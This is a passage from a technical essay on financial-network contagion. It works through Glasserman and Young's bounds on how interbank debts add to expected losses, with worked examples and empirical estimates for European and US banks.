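Weak contagion can still be likely. With q = 1, the centre of the original five-bank network has a 47 per cent chance of bringing down the other four. This counts as weak because the probability that all five default directly is higher, at 61 per cent. Weak contagion is much less likely when banks are sound. If three banks each have a 1 per cent chance of defaulting directly, weak contagion from one to the other two has a probability of at most one in a million. Glasserman and Young accept that default probabilities may not be small at times such as the run-up to the 2007–08 crisis, and say they aim to compare the two routes to default, not to estimate how likely either is.

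The comparison between contagion and direct defaults can also mislead. Suppose each outer bank had outside assets of 20 instead of 50 and owed outsiders 25 instead of 55, so that its net worth was still 5. Each bank would be safer, because it would have the same buffer and less to lose. The centre would still need to lose more than 80 to bring them down. But with q = 1, the probability of five direct defaults would fall to 30 per cent while the probability of contagion stayed at 47 per cent, so contagion would no longer be weak.

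In the extreme case, a bank has no outside assets. The survey gives the example of a mortgage company that holds mortgages worth 100 and owes 95 to a bank whose only asset is that loan. Each has a net worth of 5, so the company must lose 10 to bring down the bank. Glasserman and Young calculate that if the company has a 1 per cent chance of defaulting, its chance of losing this much is below 1 in 10,000. But the bank cannot fail any other way, so the contagion is not weak by their definition. Their theorems exclude such a bank by assuming that every bank's net worth is no larger than its outside assets. This exclusion matters for institutions that lend mainly to other institutions.

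Assuming independent shocks is unrealistic, since banks often own similar assets and lose money at the same time, but the assumption makes the test for weak contagion harder to pass. Correlation raises the probability that all the banks default directly. It doesn't change the probability that one bank's loss topples the others, which depends only on that bank's loss. In the extreme case where all five banks always lose the same fraction of their outside assets, they all default whenever that fraction exceeds 10 per cent. With q = 19, the probability of this is about 1 in 7, compared with 1 in 11,000 for independent shocks, so the system is far more dangerous, but a far smaller part of the danger comes from contagion.

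Data from Austria support the same conclusion. In *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems*, Elsinger, Lehar and Summer (2006) combined a model of banks' portfolio risks with a network of loans between all Austrian banks. They found that correlation between the banks' portfolios was a much more important source of systemic risk than contagion. Contagion was rare but could wipe out a major part of the banking system.

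Correlated losses also make banks easier to topple, which the comparison leaves out. Suppose a downturn has cost each outer bank 4 of its 50 in outside assets. All four are still solvent, but each has a net worth of only 1. Their combined net worth is now 4 instead of 20, so the centre can bring them down by losing just over 10 + 3.5 × 4 = 24 instead of 80. Neither the downturn nor a loss of that size at the centre would have toppled them alone, so these defaults aren't counted on either side of the comparison. Glasserman and Young acknowledge that their analysis of a single shocked bank is partial in this respect. This seems to me a serious limit on what "weak" can mean in a crisis, when most banks have already lost part of their net worth.

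## How much the network adds to expected losses

Theorem 3 of Glasserman and Young allows for losses at all the banks at once, so it covers downturns in which most banks have already lost part of their net worth when one fails. It limits how much the banks' debts to one another can add to the system's expected losses. The limit is the average probability that a bank defaults from its own losses, divided by the dissipation rate, the smallest share of any bank's shortfall that leaves the network at each step. If the probability is 1 per cent and the dissipation rate is 57 per cent, these debts add at most 1.75 per cent to expected losses.

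### Following a loss from bank to bank

Take one particular shock and the default set D that results from it. Every bank in D has a positive shortfall, so for these banks the shortfall equation reduces to

sᵢ = (xᵢ − wᵢ) + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ sⱼ

The sum includes only banks in D, because all the others pay in full. The term xᵢ − wᵢ is bank i's uncovered loss, the part of its own shock that exceeds its net worth. This term is negative for a bank that would have survived its own shock alone, and its size is the net worth the bank had left to absorb losses from others.

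The shortfalls on the right-hand side obey the same equation, so one can substitute it into itself again and again. Write A for the table of shares aᵢⱼ among the banks in D, and I for the identity matrix. The result is a series:

s = (x − w)(I + A + A² + A³ + …)

The first term gives the uncovered losses at the banks where they arise. The second gives the losses those banks pass on to their creditors in D, the third gives the losses passed on to the creditors' creditors, and so on. The terms shrink towards zero because some of the loss keeps falling on creditors outside the network.

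Adding up the shortfalls, and grouping them by the bank where each loss arose, gives

Σᵢ sᵢ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − wᵢ) uᵢ, where uᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ uⱼ

Here uᵢ is the node depth of bank i. As long as the default set D stays the same, one more unit of uncovered loss at bank i raises the total of all shortfalls by uᵢ. One unit of this increase is the bank's own shortfall, and the rest is what its creditors in D then fail to pay.

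In the five-bank network, the outer banks owe nothing to other banks, so each has a depth of 1. The centre owes 2/7 of its debts to them, so when all five banks are in default its depth is 1 + 2/7 = 9/7. For the shock of 100, the centre has an uncovered loss of 90 and each of the four outer banks has a net worth of 5. The total shortfall is therefore 90 × 9/7 − 4 × 5 = 95.7, the same figure found earlier. Depth can only rise as more banks default. If the centre defaults after losing less than 80, no other bank defaults and the centre's depth is 1.

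Depths are higher in the four-bank circle. When all four banks default, Glasserman and Young calculate depths of 2.18 for A, 2.35 for B, 2.71 for C and 2.09 for D. C's uncovered loss of 110, multiplied by its depth, would by itself produce shortfalls of about 298. Multiplying each of the other three banks' net worth by its depth and adding the results gives 54, which reduces the total shortfall to 244.

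### Depth as a number of steps

A defaulting bank's depth is also the average number of steps a token takes to leave the default set if it starts at that bank and moves at random from debtor to creditor. At each step, the chance of moving to a given creditor is that creditor's share of the current bank's debts. From the centre of the five-bank network, the token leaves on the first step with probability 5/7. Otherwise it moves to an outer bank and leaves on the second step, so the average is 5/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 2 = 9/7.

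Ararat and Feinstein (2025), in *Can Nash inform capital requirements?*, use the same kind of random walk to study how to divide capital requirements among banks. This requires knowing how well extra capital at one bank can substitute for capital at another. They treat everyone outside the network as a single node, "society", from which the walk never returns. They prove that a unit of capital at another bank helps a bank pay society no more than β+ units of its own capital would, where β+ is the largest financial connectivity in the system. The bound in Theorem 3 also depends on β+.

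Depth measures how far a loss at a node travels before it leaves the network. This differs from eigenvector centrality, a common measure in network research that gives a node a high score if other high-scoring nodes link to it, and that is high where losses tend to arrive. In the variant of the five-bank network where the outer banks owe one another an amount y in a ring, the centre always has the lowest centrality because no bank owes it anything. But its depth is 9/7 + 2y/385, compared with 1 + y/55 for the outer banks, so the centre is the deepest node whenever y is below 22.

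### Upper and lower limits on depth

Calculating depth exactly requires the full pattern of debts, but the random walk gives an upper limit without it. A bank owes at least 1 − β+ of its debts to outsiders, so at every step the token has at least that chance of leaving. On average it therefore takes at most 1/(1 − β+) steps. The algebra is equally short. If u is the largest depth in the default set, then u ≤ 1 + β+u, and rearranging gives

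uᵢ ≤ 1/(1 − β+)

For a lower limit, Glasserman and Young borrow the idea of cohesiveness from research on social networks. A default set has cohesiveness α if every bank in it owes at least a share α of its debts to other banks in the set, and α is the largest number for which this is true. The token's chance of leaving is then at most 1 − α at each step, so

uᵢ ≥ 1/(1 − α)

If every defaulting bank owes at least 80 per cent of its debts to other defaulting banks, each has a depth of at least 5.

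| Network, with all banks in default | Lower limit | Actual depths | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five banks | 1 | centre 1.29, outer banks 1 | 1.4 |
| Five banks with a ring of debts of 55 | 1.4 | centre 1.57, outer banks 2 | 2 |
| Four-bank circle | 2 | 2.09 to 2.71 | 5 |

The upper limit can be far too high because it depends on the single most connected bank. In the four-bank circle, that bank is C, which owes 80 per cent of its debts to other banks, so the limit is 5. This would be accurate only if the banks C owes were equally connected, but they owe half of their debts to outsiders.

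The limit disappears altogether if even one institution owes everything to others in the network. The mortgage company in Glasserman and Young's survey is such a case, since its only creditor is a bank. That bank in turn owes 60 to depositors and 30 to a second bank, which owes money only to depositors. The mortgage company has a β of 1, so the upper limit is infinite, but its actual depth is 1 + 1 + 1/3 = 7/3. (The survey gives 2.5, apparently because it treats the first bank as owing half of its debts to the second, instead of a third.)

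### Theorem 3 and its proof

Let L̄ be the expected total loss with the links, and L̄° the expected total loss in the comparison system, where the links are gone and every bank keeps its net worth. Let δᵢ be the probability that bank i's own shock reaches its net worth. Theorem 3 states that

L̄ / L̄° ≤ 1 + Σ δᵢcᵢ / [(1 − β+) Σ cᵢ]

In their December 2013 draft, Glasserman and Young define the total loss as the larger of the two versions described earlier, but use the smaller one in the proof. According to a footnote in their survey, they prove the theorem for the smaller total in the version published in 2015, and the bound holds for both totals.

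The proof begins with the smaller total, written in terms of depths:

L(X) = Σ min(Xᵢ, wᵢ) + Σ (Xᵢ − wᵢ) uᵢ(X)

The depths depend on which banks default, and so on the shocks at all the banks together. The proof removes this complication by replacing every depth with its upper limit. It also counts negative uncovered losses as zero, which ignores whatever net worth the banks toppled by contagion still had. Both changes can only raise the total. With a superscript plus to mark that negative values count as zero, the averages satisfy

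L̄ ≤ Σ E[min(Xᵢ, wᵢ)] + Σ E[(Xᵢ − wᵢ)⁺] / (1 − β+)

Next comes the increasing failure rate, the condition from Theorem 2. It makes a loss that has reached wᵢ no more likely to grow by a further amount t than a new loss is to reach t. Adding this up over all values of t shows that the average uncovered loss of a bank that defaults directly is no larger than the average of all its losses, E[Xᵢ]. Reliability theorists say of machines with this property that "new is better than used in expectation". A direct default has probability δᵢ, so

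E[(Xᵢ − wᵢ)⁺] ≤ δᵢ E[Xᵢ]

Since min(Xᵢ, wᵢ) is never more than Xᵢ, it follows that

L̄ ≤ Σ E[Xᵢ] + Σ δᵢ E[Xᵢ] / (1 − β+)

Without the links, each shock falls partly on the bank's net worth and partly on its creditors, and goes no further. The expected loss L̄° is therefore simply Σ E[Xᵢ]. Dividing by it gives

L̄ / L̄° ≤ 1 + Σ δᵢ E[Xᵢ] / [(1 − β+) Σ E[Xᵢ]]

Finally, the theorem assumes that shocks are proportional to outside assets, so every bank's expected loss is the same fraction of its outside assets. This fraction cancels, leaving cᵢ in place of E[Xᵢ].

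Replacing min(Xᵢ, wᵢ) with Xᵢ gives away more than necessary, because it counts each uncovered loss once in the first sum and again in the second. Without that double counting, the numerator gains a factor of β+:

L̄ / L̄° ≤ 1 + β+ Σ δᵢcᵢ / [(1 − β+) Σ cᵢ]

This version makes more sense when β+ is small. If no bank owes another anything, β+ is zero and the network adds nothing to expected losses, but the published formula still allows an increase equal to the average default probability. When β+ is close to 1, the two versions are almost the same.

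### What the formula gives

In their example, Glasserman and Young use a β+ of 0.43, which they estimate from data on European banks, and assume that no bank has more than a 1 per cent chance of defaulting directly. The bound is then 1 + 0.01/0.57 = 1.0175, an increase of 1.75 per cent. The tighter version gives 0.75 per cent.

The published formula gives these upper limits on the increase in expected losses for other values:

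| β+ | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.13% | 1.25% | 6.3% |
| 0.43 | 0.18% | 1.75% | 8.8% |
| 0.70 | 0.33% | 3.3% | 17% |
| 0.90 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 100% | 500% |

The bound becomes useless as β+ approaches 1. Losses may still be small in that case, as the mortgage company example shows, but the bound can't rule out large ones. Because β+ is a maximum, one small institution that borrows only from banks is enough to make the bound useless for the entire system.

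The bound uses an average of the banks' default probabilities weighted by outside assets, so a risky bank with large outside assets raises it more than an equally risky bank with small ones. Glasserman and Young note that the formula combines the soundness of individual banks, which supervisors have traditionally monitored, with a property of the whole system. Halving the banks' default probabilities halves the bound, and so does raising the dissipation rate from 10 to 20 per cent.

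Visentin and colleagues bound owners' further losses by the sum of βᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ) over the banks that default directly, which leads to an even lower figure. If the shocks again have an increasing failure rate, the expected value of this bound is at most Σ βᵢδᵢE[Xᵢ], or 0.43 per cent of the expected initial shock in the example. This expression isn't divided by 1 − β+ because owners lose each unit of money only once, whereas the total in Theorem 3 includes it again for every bank that fails to pass it on.

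Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York use Glasserman and Young's bound to estimate expected losses from default across the whole US financial system in a post on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. They explain that one could instead infer the links between institutions from data such as stock returns, which requires a further model, or study a single market small enough for every exposure to be known.

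### What each assumption does

The assumption that shocks are proportional matters least. It lets the bound use outside assets, which are public, as weights instead of expected losses, which are not. If shocks are not proportional, the bound still holds with expected losses as the weights. A weighted average can't exceed its largest value, so if every δ is at most 1 per cent and β+ is 0.43, the network adds at most 1.75 per cent to expected losses with either set of weights.

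The assumption of an increasing failure rate matters much more, because it prevents rare losses from being far larger than ordinary ones. Suppose a group of identical banks have outside leverage of 20 and owe 43 per cent of their debts to one another. In 99 years out of 100 they lose nothing, and in the remaining year each loses half of its outside assets. Each bank has a 1 per cent chance of default, but its uncovered loss when it defaults is 45 per cent of its outside assets, 90 times its average loss of 0.5 per cent. Every bank has a depth of 1/0.57, and the links add 68 per cent to the expected loss. A calculation based only on the default probabilities and β+ would have put the increase at no more than 1.75 per cent.

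If β+ is below 1, each step removes at least a fixed share of the loss. The pro rata rule matters just as much, because if banks paid outsiders first, less of the loss would leave the network than the dissipation rate implies.

The theorem also assumes that losses spread between banks only through unpaid debts. Each unit of shortfall costs creditors exactly one unit, and solvent banks pass on no losses. Bankruptcy costs would make creditors lose more per unit of shortfall, so losses would shrink more slowly from step to step, or even grow. Markdowns before default and forced sales would also spread losses from banks that can still pay, which have a depth of zero in the formula.

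The theorem does not require the shocks to be independent. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the shocks are correlated, and the proof replaces the depth, the only quantity that depends on several shocks at once, with a constant. The theorem therefore covers a property crash that hits every bank on the same day, provided each bank's own losses have an increasing failure rate.

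In the five-bank network, the links add much less to expected losses than the bound allows. With the loss distribution used earlier (p = 1 and q = 19), each bank loses on average 5 per cent of its outside assets. The centre has a 27 per cent chance of defaulting directly and each outer bank a 14 per cent chance, so these are very unsafe banks. Under Theorem 3, the links can add at most 27 per cent to expected losses. If the shocks are independent, they add about 0.5 per cent. If all five banks always lose the same fraction of their outside assets, the links add 2.7 per cent, because the centre's shortfall then hits the outer banks when they have little net worth left. This is about five times the effect with independent shocks, but still only a tenth of the bound.

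### An average over every shock

Both averages compared in Theorem 3 include the cases where banks lose a little and none default. The links add nothing to losses in those cases, but the losses still count in the denominator, so the bound can be low even if the links add a lot to losses in a crisis.

Suppose a banking system loses 5 billion euros in an average year, and its banks default only in the worst 1 per cent of years, all together. A 1.75 per cent increase in expected losses is 87.5 million euros a year. But the links can add to losses only in years with defaults, so the extra loss in such a year could average 8.75 billion euros, or 1.75 times the loss in an average year. The 8.75 billion figure is more relevant to a regulator who wants to know whether the system would survive a crisis.

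An average also requires probabilities, which supervisors may not have. Calafiore, Della Rossa and Proskurnikov (2026), in *Worst-Case Contagion in Financial Networks*, look instead for the most damaging shock of a given size. They let the prices of assets that several banks hold move by up to a chosen amount, and calculate the largest total that the banks could then fail to pay one another. This worst-case loss is zero for small price movements. Once some bank could default, it grows in straight segments, each steeper than the last. If the movements are large enough that a bank's outside debts could exceed everything it has, the worst-case loss can jump. In this model, a bank's outside debts in effect come before its debts to other banks, so losses do not pass to outsiders at the rate that Theorem 3 relies on.

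## What the bounds give on real banking data

At the end of 2010, the 50 largest banks in Europe's 2011 stress test had outside assets averaging 24.9 times their net worth. Glasserman and Young estimate that these banks owed an average of 14.9 per cent of their debts to other financial institutions. On average, a bank's contagion index was 3.2 times its net worth. A typical bank's unpaid debts alone therefore could not bring down a group of other banks with a combined net worth more than 3.2 times its own.

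The index varied widely between banks. It was 1.1 times net worth at Barclays and 13.6 times at Norddeutsche Landesbank. The two had similar outside leverage, but Norddeutsche Landesbank owed other institutions an estimated 41 per cent of its debts and Barclays 3 per cent.

### Europe's largest banks

The European Banking Authority published the total assets, equity and claims on other financial institutions of 90 banks. Subtracting the claims from total assets gives each bank's outside assets. The published results do not include how much each bank owed to other institutions, so Glasserman and Young assume that its debts to them equalled its claims on them. They drop the ten smallest banks and any country with a single bank, which leaves 76 banks. Dexia and DZ Bank have the highest estimated connectivity, 43 per cent, the value of β+ used in the last section's example.

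The assumption is reasonable for the system as a whole, because one institution's claim is another's debt, but it can be badly wrong for a single bank. A bank that borrows heavily from other banks but lends them little will seem much less connected than it is.

Glasserman and Young check how much such errors could matter. They take each of the five largest banks in turn and ask whether contagion from it to pairs of banks further down the list would be weak, meaning no more likely than direct defaults. For contagion from BNP Paribas to Deutsche Bank and HSBC, the condition holds with a wide margin. BNP's connectivity would have to be 85.7 per cent, instead of the estimated 4.6 per cent, before it failed. The margin shrinks as the target banks get smaller:

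| Source | Outside assets (€ billion) | Estimated connectivity | Contagion index (€ billion) | Pairs for which the condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas | 1,908 | 4.6% | 86 | 1 |
| Deutsche Bank | 1,711 | 10.4% | 174 | 19 |
| HSBC | 1,571 | 12.5% | 186 | 20 |
| Barclays | 1,672 | 3.2% | 52 | 0 |
| Crédit Agricole | 1,420 | 5.7% | 79 | 0 |

All the failures involve pairs in the lower half of the list. Within countries, too, the condition holds for every bank when the targets are the next two largest banks, but it often fails when they are the two smallest. The lowest ratio is for the Spanish bank BBVA, whose contagion index is about five times the level at which contagion to the two smallest Spanish banks would be weak.

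When the condition fails, the theorem no longer rules out contagion being more likely than direct default. In the most extreme combination, HSBC with EFG Eurobank and Espírito Santo, the upper limit on the probability of contagion is about 6 per cent higher than the probability that all three banks default directly, if all loss fractions are equally likely. With the more realistic loss distribution used earlier (q = 19), the limit is about three times the probability of direct defaults, although both are far smaller.

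### American firms from 2002 to 2016

Glasserman and Young expected contagion to be even less likely in the United States, because American commercial banks had about half the leverage of European ones and Federal Reserve data suggested an average connectivity of only about 3 per cent. Duarte and Jones (2017), in *Empirical Network Contagion for U.S. Financial Institutions*, reached a different conclusion. They estimated the bound on expected losses for every quarter from 2002 to 2016 in a network of bank holding companies (the parent companies of US banks), broker-dealers, insurers and other financial firms.

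For the holding companies, Duarte and Jones classified each line of the regulatory balance sheet as inside or outside the network, and split ambiguous lines evenly between the two. For most other firms, they used sector-wide totals. The default probabilities come from Moody's, which fits its model to past defaults and counts a government rescue as a default if the firm would otherwise have failed.

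The bound was close to zero until the end of 2007. It reached 11.4 per cent in late 2008 and 25 per cent in the first quarter of 2009, then fell to 12.5 per cent by the end of that year. By 2015 it had returned to its pre-crisis level.

Duarte and Jones trace these movements to two factors, the average default probability and a connectivity multiplier, 1/(1 − β+). Before the crisis, default probabilities were tiny and the multiplier drifted down by about 10 per cent. In 2008 default probabilities rose sharply, but firms cut their exposures to one another, which lowered the multiplier and held the bound down. In early 2009 both factors rose. Default probabilities account for most of the change over time. When they set every firm's default probability to 6 per cent throughout, the bound was high in every quarter, including the calm ones.

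The rise in connectivity in 2009 is partly a result of how Duarte and Jones built their sample. They attribute the rise to failures and mergers, but Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley also became bank holding companies during the crisis, and from 2009 on one of them was always the most connected company in the sample. Before that, both were part of the broker-dealer sector, which Duarte and Jones left out when they looked for the highest connectivity. Choosing the most connected company only from those present throughout the period had a noticeable but modest effect on the bound.

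The European bound of 1.75 per cent is much lower than the 25 per cent bound mainly because Glasserman and Young assumed a default probability of 1 per cent, which is low for a crisis. With a multiplier of about 3, a bound of 25 per cent requires an average default probability of about 8 per cent. At that probability, the European bound would be 14 per cent. The difference between the two results therefore comes less from the structure of the networks than from how close the banks were to failure.

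Connectivity is also higher in the American estimates, ranging from 28 to 58 per cent across 19 of the largest holding companies at the end of 2016. Much of the gap between these figures and the earlier 3 per cent is probably due to definitions, because Duarte and Jones count all uninsured domestic deposits as debts to other financial firms, which they admit is unrealistic for most banks. These deposits made up 55 per cent of the holding companies' debts inside the network. Counting only a fifth of them changes the bound little, presumably because the bound depends on the single most connected company, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley relied less on deposits than ordinary banks.

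Theorem 3 does not guarantee that the 25 per cent is an upper bound, because it requires the highest connectivity of any firm in the network, and Duarte and Jones use the highest among the 20 largest holding companies. A much smaller company, Investors Financial Services, had a connectivity above 95 per cent for several years before State Street bought it in 2007. Including it would have pushed the multiplier above 20. Leaving it out makes the measure a better gauge of the system's condition.

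The choice of firms probably also explains why the published peaks differ. *How Large Are Default Spillovers in the U.S. Financial System?*, a Liberty Street Economics post from June 2019, puts the peak at 40 per cent, while the October 2019 revision of *Empirical Network Contagion for U.S. Financial Institutions* puts it at 25 per cent. The post treats the ten largest broker-dealers as a separate node. Slides with the same title as the paper (Duarte and Jones, 2020) do the same and show that these dealers usually had the highest connectivity. The bound is very sensitive to β+ at this level. With a default probability of 8 per cent, raising β+ from 0.68 to 0.80 increases the bound from 25 to 40 per cent.

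### The best and worst networks

A bound of 25 per cent is compatible with an actual effect close to zero. To narrow the range, Duarte and Jones took ten large firms in the second half of 2008, including Citigroup, AIG and Lehman Brothers. They considered every pattern of debts consistent with each firm's totals, and picked out the patterns that would add the most and the least to expected losses. According to Duarte and Jones, the worst network added 2.5 per cent and the best 0.2 per cent. (The slides date this exercise to the fourth quarter of 2008 and the blog post to the third, which is more plausible because Lehman went bankrupt in September.)

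The worst network had more links than the best, and in it AIG, JPMorgan and especially Lehman had large exposures to Citibank. Who owed whom could thus change the effect more than tenfold. Yet even the worst network added far less than the 11.4 per cent that the bound allowed for the whole system in late 2008. The comparison is rough, because the networks covered only ten firms, which would have their own bound, but it suggests that the bound was several times too high even for the most dangerous pattern of debts. This is to be expected, because the proof treats every defaulting bank as if it were as deep in the network as β+ allows.

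In *Systemic risk in empirical interbank networks*, Ferracci and Cimini (2021) tested how much the pattern of lending matters, using records of overnight loans between banks on e-MID, an Italian electronic market, from 2005 to 2012. For each year they compared the real network with random ones in which each bank kept its total lending, total borrowing and number of counterparties. The banks in the data are anonymous, so Ferracci and Cimini had to estimate each bank's equity from its lending and borrowing, but they used the same estimates in the real and random networks.

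In most years the real network was about as risky as the random ones. In 2009 it was safer, which Ferracci and Cimini link to banks' greater caution about their counterparties after Lehman's failure. In 2012 it was riskier, and they argue that cheap three-year loans from the European Central Bank had made banks less careful. Individual banks were often considerably more or less dangerous than their balance sheets implied. Totals for each bank therefore seem to be a fair guide to the whole system's risk in ordinary times, but a poor way to identify the most dangerous bank.

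### The Contagion Index in the United States

This is a problem for the US Office of Financial Research, which uses such totals to compare individual banks. The office calculates its Contagion Index from regulatory filings and measures connectivity as the share of a bank's unsecured liabilities that other financial institutions hold. It ranked American banks by the index in its *OFR G-SIB Updates* (2017). JPMorgan Chase came first when the office launched its quarterly monitor in February 2020, according to RegReport's *JP Morgan Chase gets top scores from large bank systemic risk monitor* (2020).

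Duarte and Jones calculated the same index from their own data. These are their figures for the four highest-ranked banks at the end of 2016, in billions of dollars:

| Bank | Net worth | Outside assets | Connectivity | Contagion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 254 | 1,683 | 54% | 768 |
| Bank of America | 267 | 1,727 | 50% | 733 |
| Wells Fargo | 201 | 1,601 | 45% | 624 |
| Citigroup | 226 | 1,298 | 48% | 519 |

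JPMorgan's index is 3.0 times its net worth, close to the European average of 3.2. Its connectivity is much higher than a typical European bank's, but its outside leverage is only 6.6. The dollar amounts depend heavily on how uninsured deposits are treated, so they are not interchangeable with the official figures, which use a narrower definition of connectivity.

Each index in the table is larger than the net worth of any of the other banks, so the bound does not rule out one of the four bringing down another. Nor does it rule out JPMorgan bringing down all three of the others, because their combined net worth of 693 billion dollars is less than JPMorgan's index. But JPMorgan would first have to lose more than 90 per cent of its outside assets. Contagion among the four is also weak, because each bank's outside assets are larger than any of the indices.

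### Simulations of domino defaults

Economists were simulating chains of default well before Glasserman and Young derived their bounds. *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2011) reviews more than 15 such studies. In most of them, a single bank fails without warning, its creditors lose a fixed share of what they lent it, and any creditor that loses more than its equity fails too.

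The results vary by country. In the worst cases, contagion destroyed banks with 20 per cent of the system's assets in Belgium and 16 per cent in Italy and the United Kingdom. Studies of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland found little contagion. In Germany the worst case was about three quarters of the system, but only 15 per cent once the researchers included the guarantees that then protected many German banks. A Dutch study also found a worst case of about three quarters, but in that scenario the entire European banking system outside the Netherlands was treated as one bank and failed. The failure of a single Dutch bank destroyed at most 7 per cent.

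These worst cases are compatible with a low bound on expected losses because they assume that a large bank has already failed and, usually, that its creditors lose a large share of their claims. Actual losses can be much smaller. The creditors of Herstatt, a German bank that collapsed in 1974, eventually recovered 72 per cent of their money. But in a Swedish study that simulated creditors losing 40 per cent of their claims, the failure of one of the four largest banks brought down others about half the time.

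*How interbank lending amplifies overlapping portfolio contagion* (2013) reports later simulations of the Austrian network, in which the probability of contagion was up to a few per cent and contagion affected few banks on average when it occurred. BFSI insights' *Integrating contagion risk into the 2025 EU-wide stress test* (2025), a summary of a European Central Bank analysis, reports that banks' core capital ratio fell by an average of 0.29 percentage points in a model that also includes investment funds and insurers. That figure measures lost capital, so it cannot be compared directly with the bound.

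Upper knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on loans to other banks, although Herstatt's collapse came close to causing one. This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because governments often intervene before a chain of defaults starts. Almost three quarters of the 104 bank failures that Charles Goodhart and Dirk Schoenmaker studied in 1995 involved a bailout.

Upper's main criticism of the simulations is that the banks in them do nothing as their debtors get into trouble. Real banks cut credit lines and refuse to renew loans, which can hasten the failure they fear. For months before it went bankrupt, Lehman Brothers had increasing difficulty borrowing. No major institution failed because of its direct exposure to Lehman, perhaps thanks to massive government support. But losses on Lehman's debt set off a run on large money market funds, which none of the simulations had included.

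## When the shock is large, concentrated or heavy-tailed

Theorem 3's bound on expected losses is low mainly because defaults are rare. If β+ is 0.43 and banks have a 1 per cent chance of defaulting directly, the tighter version of the formula implies that the links add at most 0.75 per cent to expected losses. But once a bank has failed, the 1 per cent chance no longer lowers the bound, so the same proof gives a much higher limit for a shock that has happened.

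### The limit for a particular shock

For any given shock, the total loss is at most the part that net worth absorbs, plus the uncovered losses multiplied by the greatest possible depth, 1/(1 − β+). Without the links, each uncovered loss counts only once. The links therefore add at most β+/(1 − β+) for every unit of uncovered loss. If U is the share of the initial shock that the struck banks' own net worth does not cover, then

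L(x) / L°(x) ≤ 1 + U × β+/(1 − β+)

This holds for every shock, regardless of how shocks are distributed. Averaging it over shocks gives the tighter version of Theorem 3, with δ in place of U, because expected uncovered losses are at most a fraction δ of expected shocks when the shock distribution has an increasing failure rate. In a crisis, however, U can be close to 1.

| β+ | Average over all shocks, δ = 1% | U = 10% | U = 50% | U = 90% |
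|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 13% | 23% |
| 0.43 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 38% | 68% |
| 0.70 | 2.3% | 23% | 117% | 210% |
| 0.90 | 9% | 90% | 450% | 810% |

In a highly leveraged bank, even a small percentage loss on outside assets can make U large. The big European banks had outside assets averaging 24.9 times their net worth, so if a typical bank had lost 8 per cent of its outside assets, its net worth would have covered only half the loss.

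Losses reach the limit when all the defaulting banks have a connectivity of β+, owe their interbank debts to one another and have lost all their net worth to their own shocks. The shortfalls then add up to exactly 1/(1 − β+) times the uncovered loss, or ten times if β+ is 0.9.

### When one bank takes the whole loss

If the entire shock strikes bank i, the bank's own connectivity limits the first step, and its depth is at most 1 + βᵢ/(1 − β+). The limit becomes

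L(x) / L°(x) ≤ 1 + (1 − wᵢ/x) × βᵢ/(1 − β+)

If the centre of the five-bank network loses all 150 of its outside assets, the formula allows the links to add up to 37 per cent to the loss. They add 13 per cent, because each of the four outer banks falls 5 short of what it owes. That is still far above the average of 0.5 per cent found earlier for independent shocks. If each outer bank also owed the next one 550 in a ring, the links would add 220, which is more than the shock, although owners and outside creditors would still lose only 150 in total.

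Concentration also raises the average default probability in Theorem 3, because the weights are really the banks' expected losses. If only one bank is exposed to shocks, its default probability is the only one that counts. If that probability is 20 per cent and β+ is 0.43, the published bound is 35 per cent.

Even when large losses are fairly unlikely, the loss that links can add is very different when averaged over all shocks than when averaged over defaults. Suppose a single bank is exposed to exponentially distributed losses, has a 1 per cent chance of defaulting directly, and has a connectivity of 0.43, the highest in the system. Measured in units of its average loss, its net worth is then 4.6. When it defaults, the whole shock averages 5.6 and the uncovered part averages 1, so U is about 18 per cent. The links can add at most 13 per cent to losses when the bank defaults, compared with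 0.75 per cent over all shocks.

### Heavy tails

A heavy-tailed distribution produces very large losses much more often than an exponential one. Its failure rate falls as losses grow, so neither Theorem 2 nor Theorem 3 applies. For example, the five-bank network could face independent shocks that each exceed t with probability 1/(1 + t/10)². Their mean is 10, the same as in the earlier exponential example.

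| Shocks with a mean of 10 | Contagion from the centre to all four others | Direct default of all five |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, independent | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Heavy-tailed, independent | 1 in 81 | 1 in 103 |
| Heavy-tailed, with a shared factor | 1 in 81 | 1 in 16 |

With independent heavy-tailed shocks, contagion is more likely than direct default, even though contagion requires a loss of 80 at one bank and direct defaults require losses totaling only 30. The first half of Proposition 2 in Glasserman and Young establishes this reversal for shocks whose tails shrink like a power of their size, assuming for simplicity that nothing leaks to outside creditors. If every bank's net worth is large enough, one loss equal to the sum of all their net worths is more likely than a separate loss at each bank that wipes out its own. The probability that several independent losses all occur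 is the product of their small individual probabilities, whereas a heavy tail makes one enormous loss only moderately less likely than a large one.

The second half of the proposition makes the banks' losses dependent. Each bank's random draw is divided by the same random number, so when that number is small, every bank suffers a large loss at once. The last row of the table uses exponential draws with such a divisor. Each bank's own risk is the same as in the row above, so the chance of contagion does not change. But direct defaults become more than six times as likely, so contagion is weak again.

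Glasserman and Young state this result in their December 2013 draft for the squares of Student t variables, which are squared normal draws over a shared divisor. For those shocks the inequality is reversed. A squared normal draw exceeds 2 with probability 16 per cent, while two independent ones both exceed 1 with probability only 10 per cent, so one big loss is more likely than two smaller ones whatever the divisor is. The result holds for the absolute values of the same variables, where the corresponding figures are 5 and 10 per cent. Dependence can therefore restore weak contagion, but a shared factor is not always enough.

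### Dense networks and sparse ones

Theorem 3 holds for every pattern of debts, so it cannot show which pattern is safest. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, find that the safest pattern depends on the size of the shock. They compare networks of identical banks by the number of defaults, because a bank that defaults must abandon a project that would have paid off later. Each bank must pay its outside creditors in full before it pays other banks anything.

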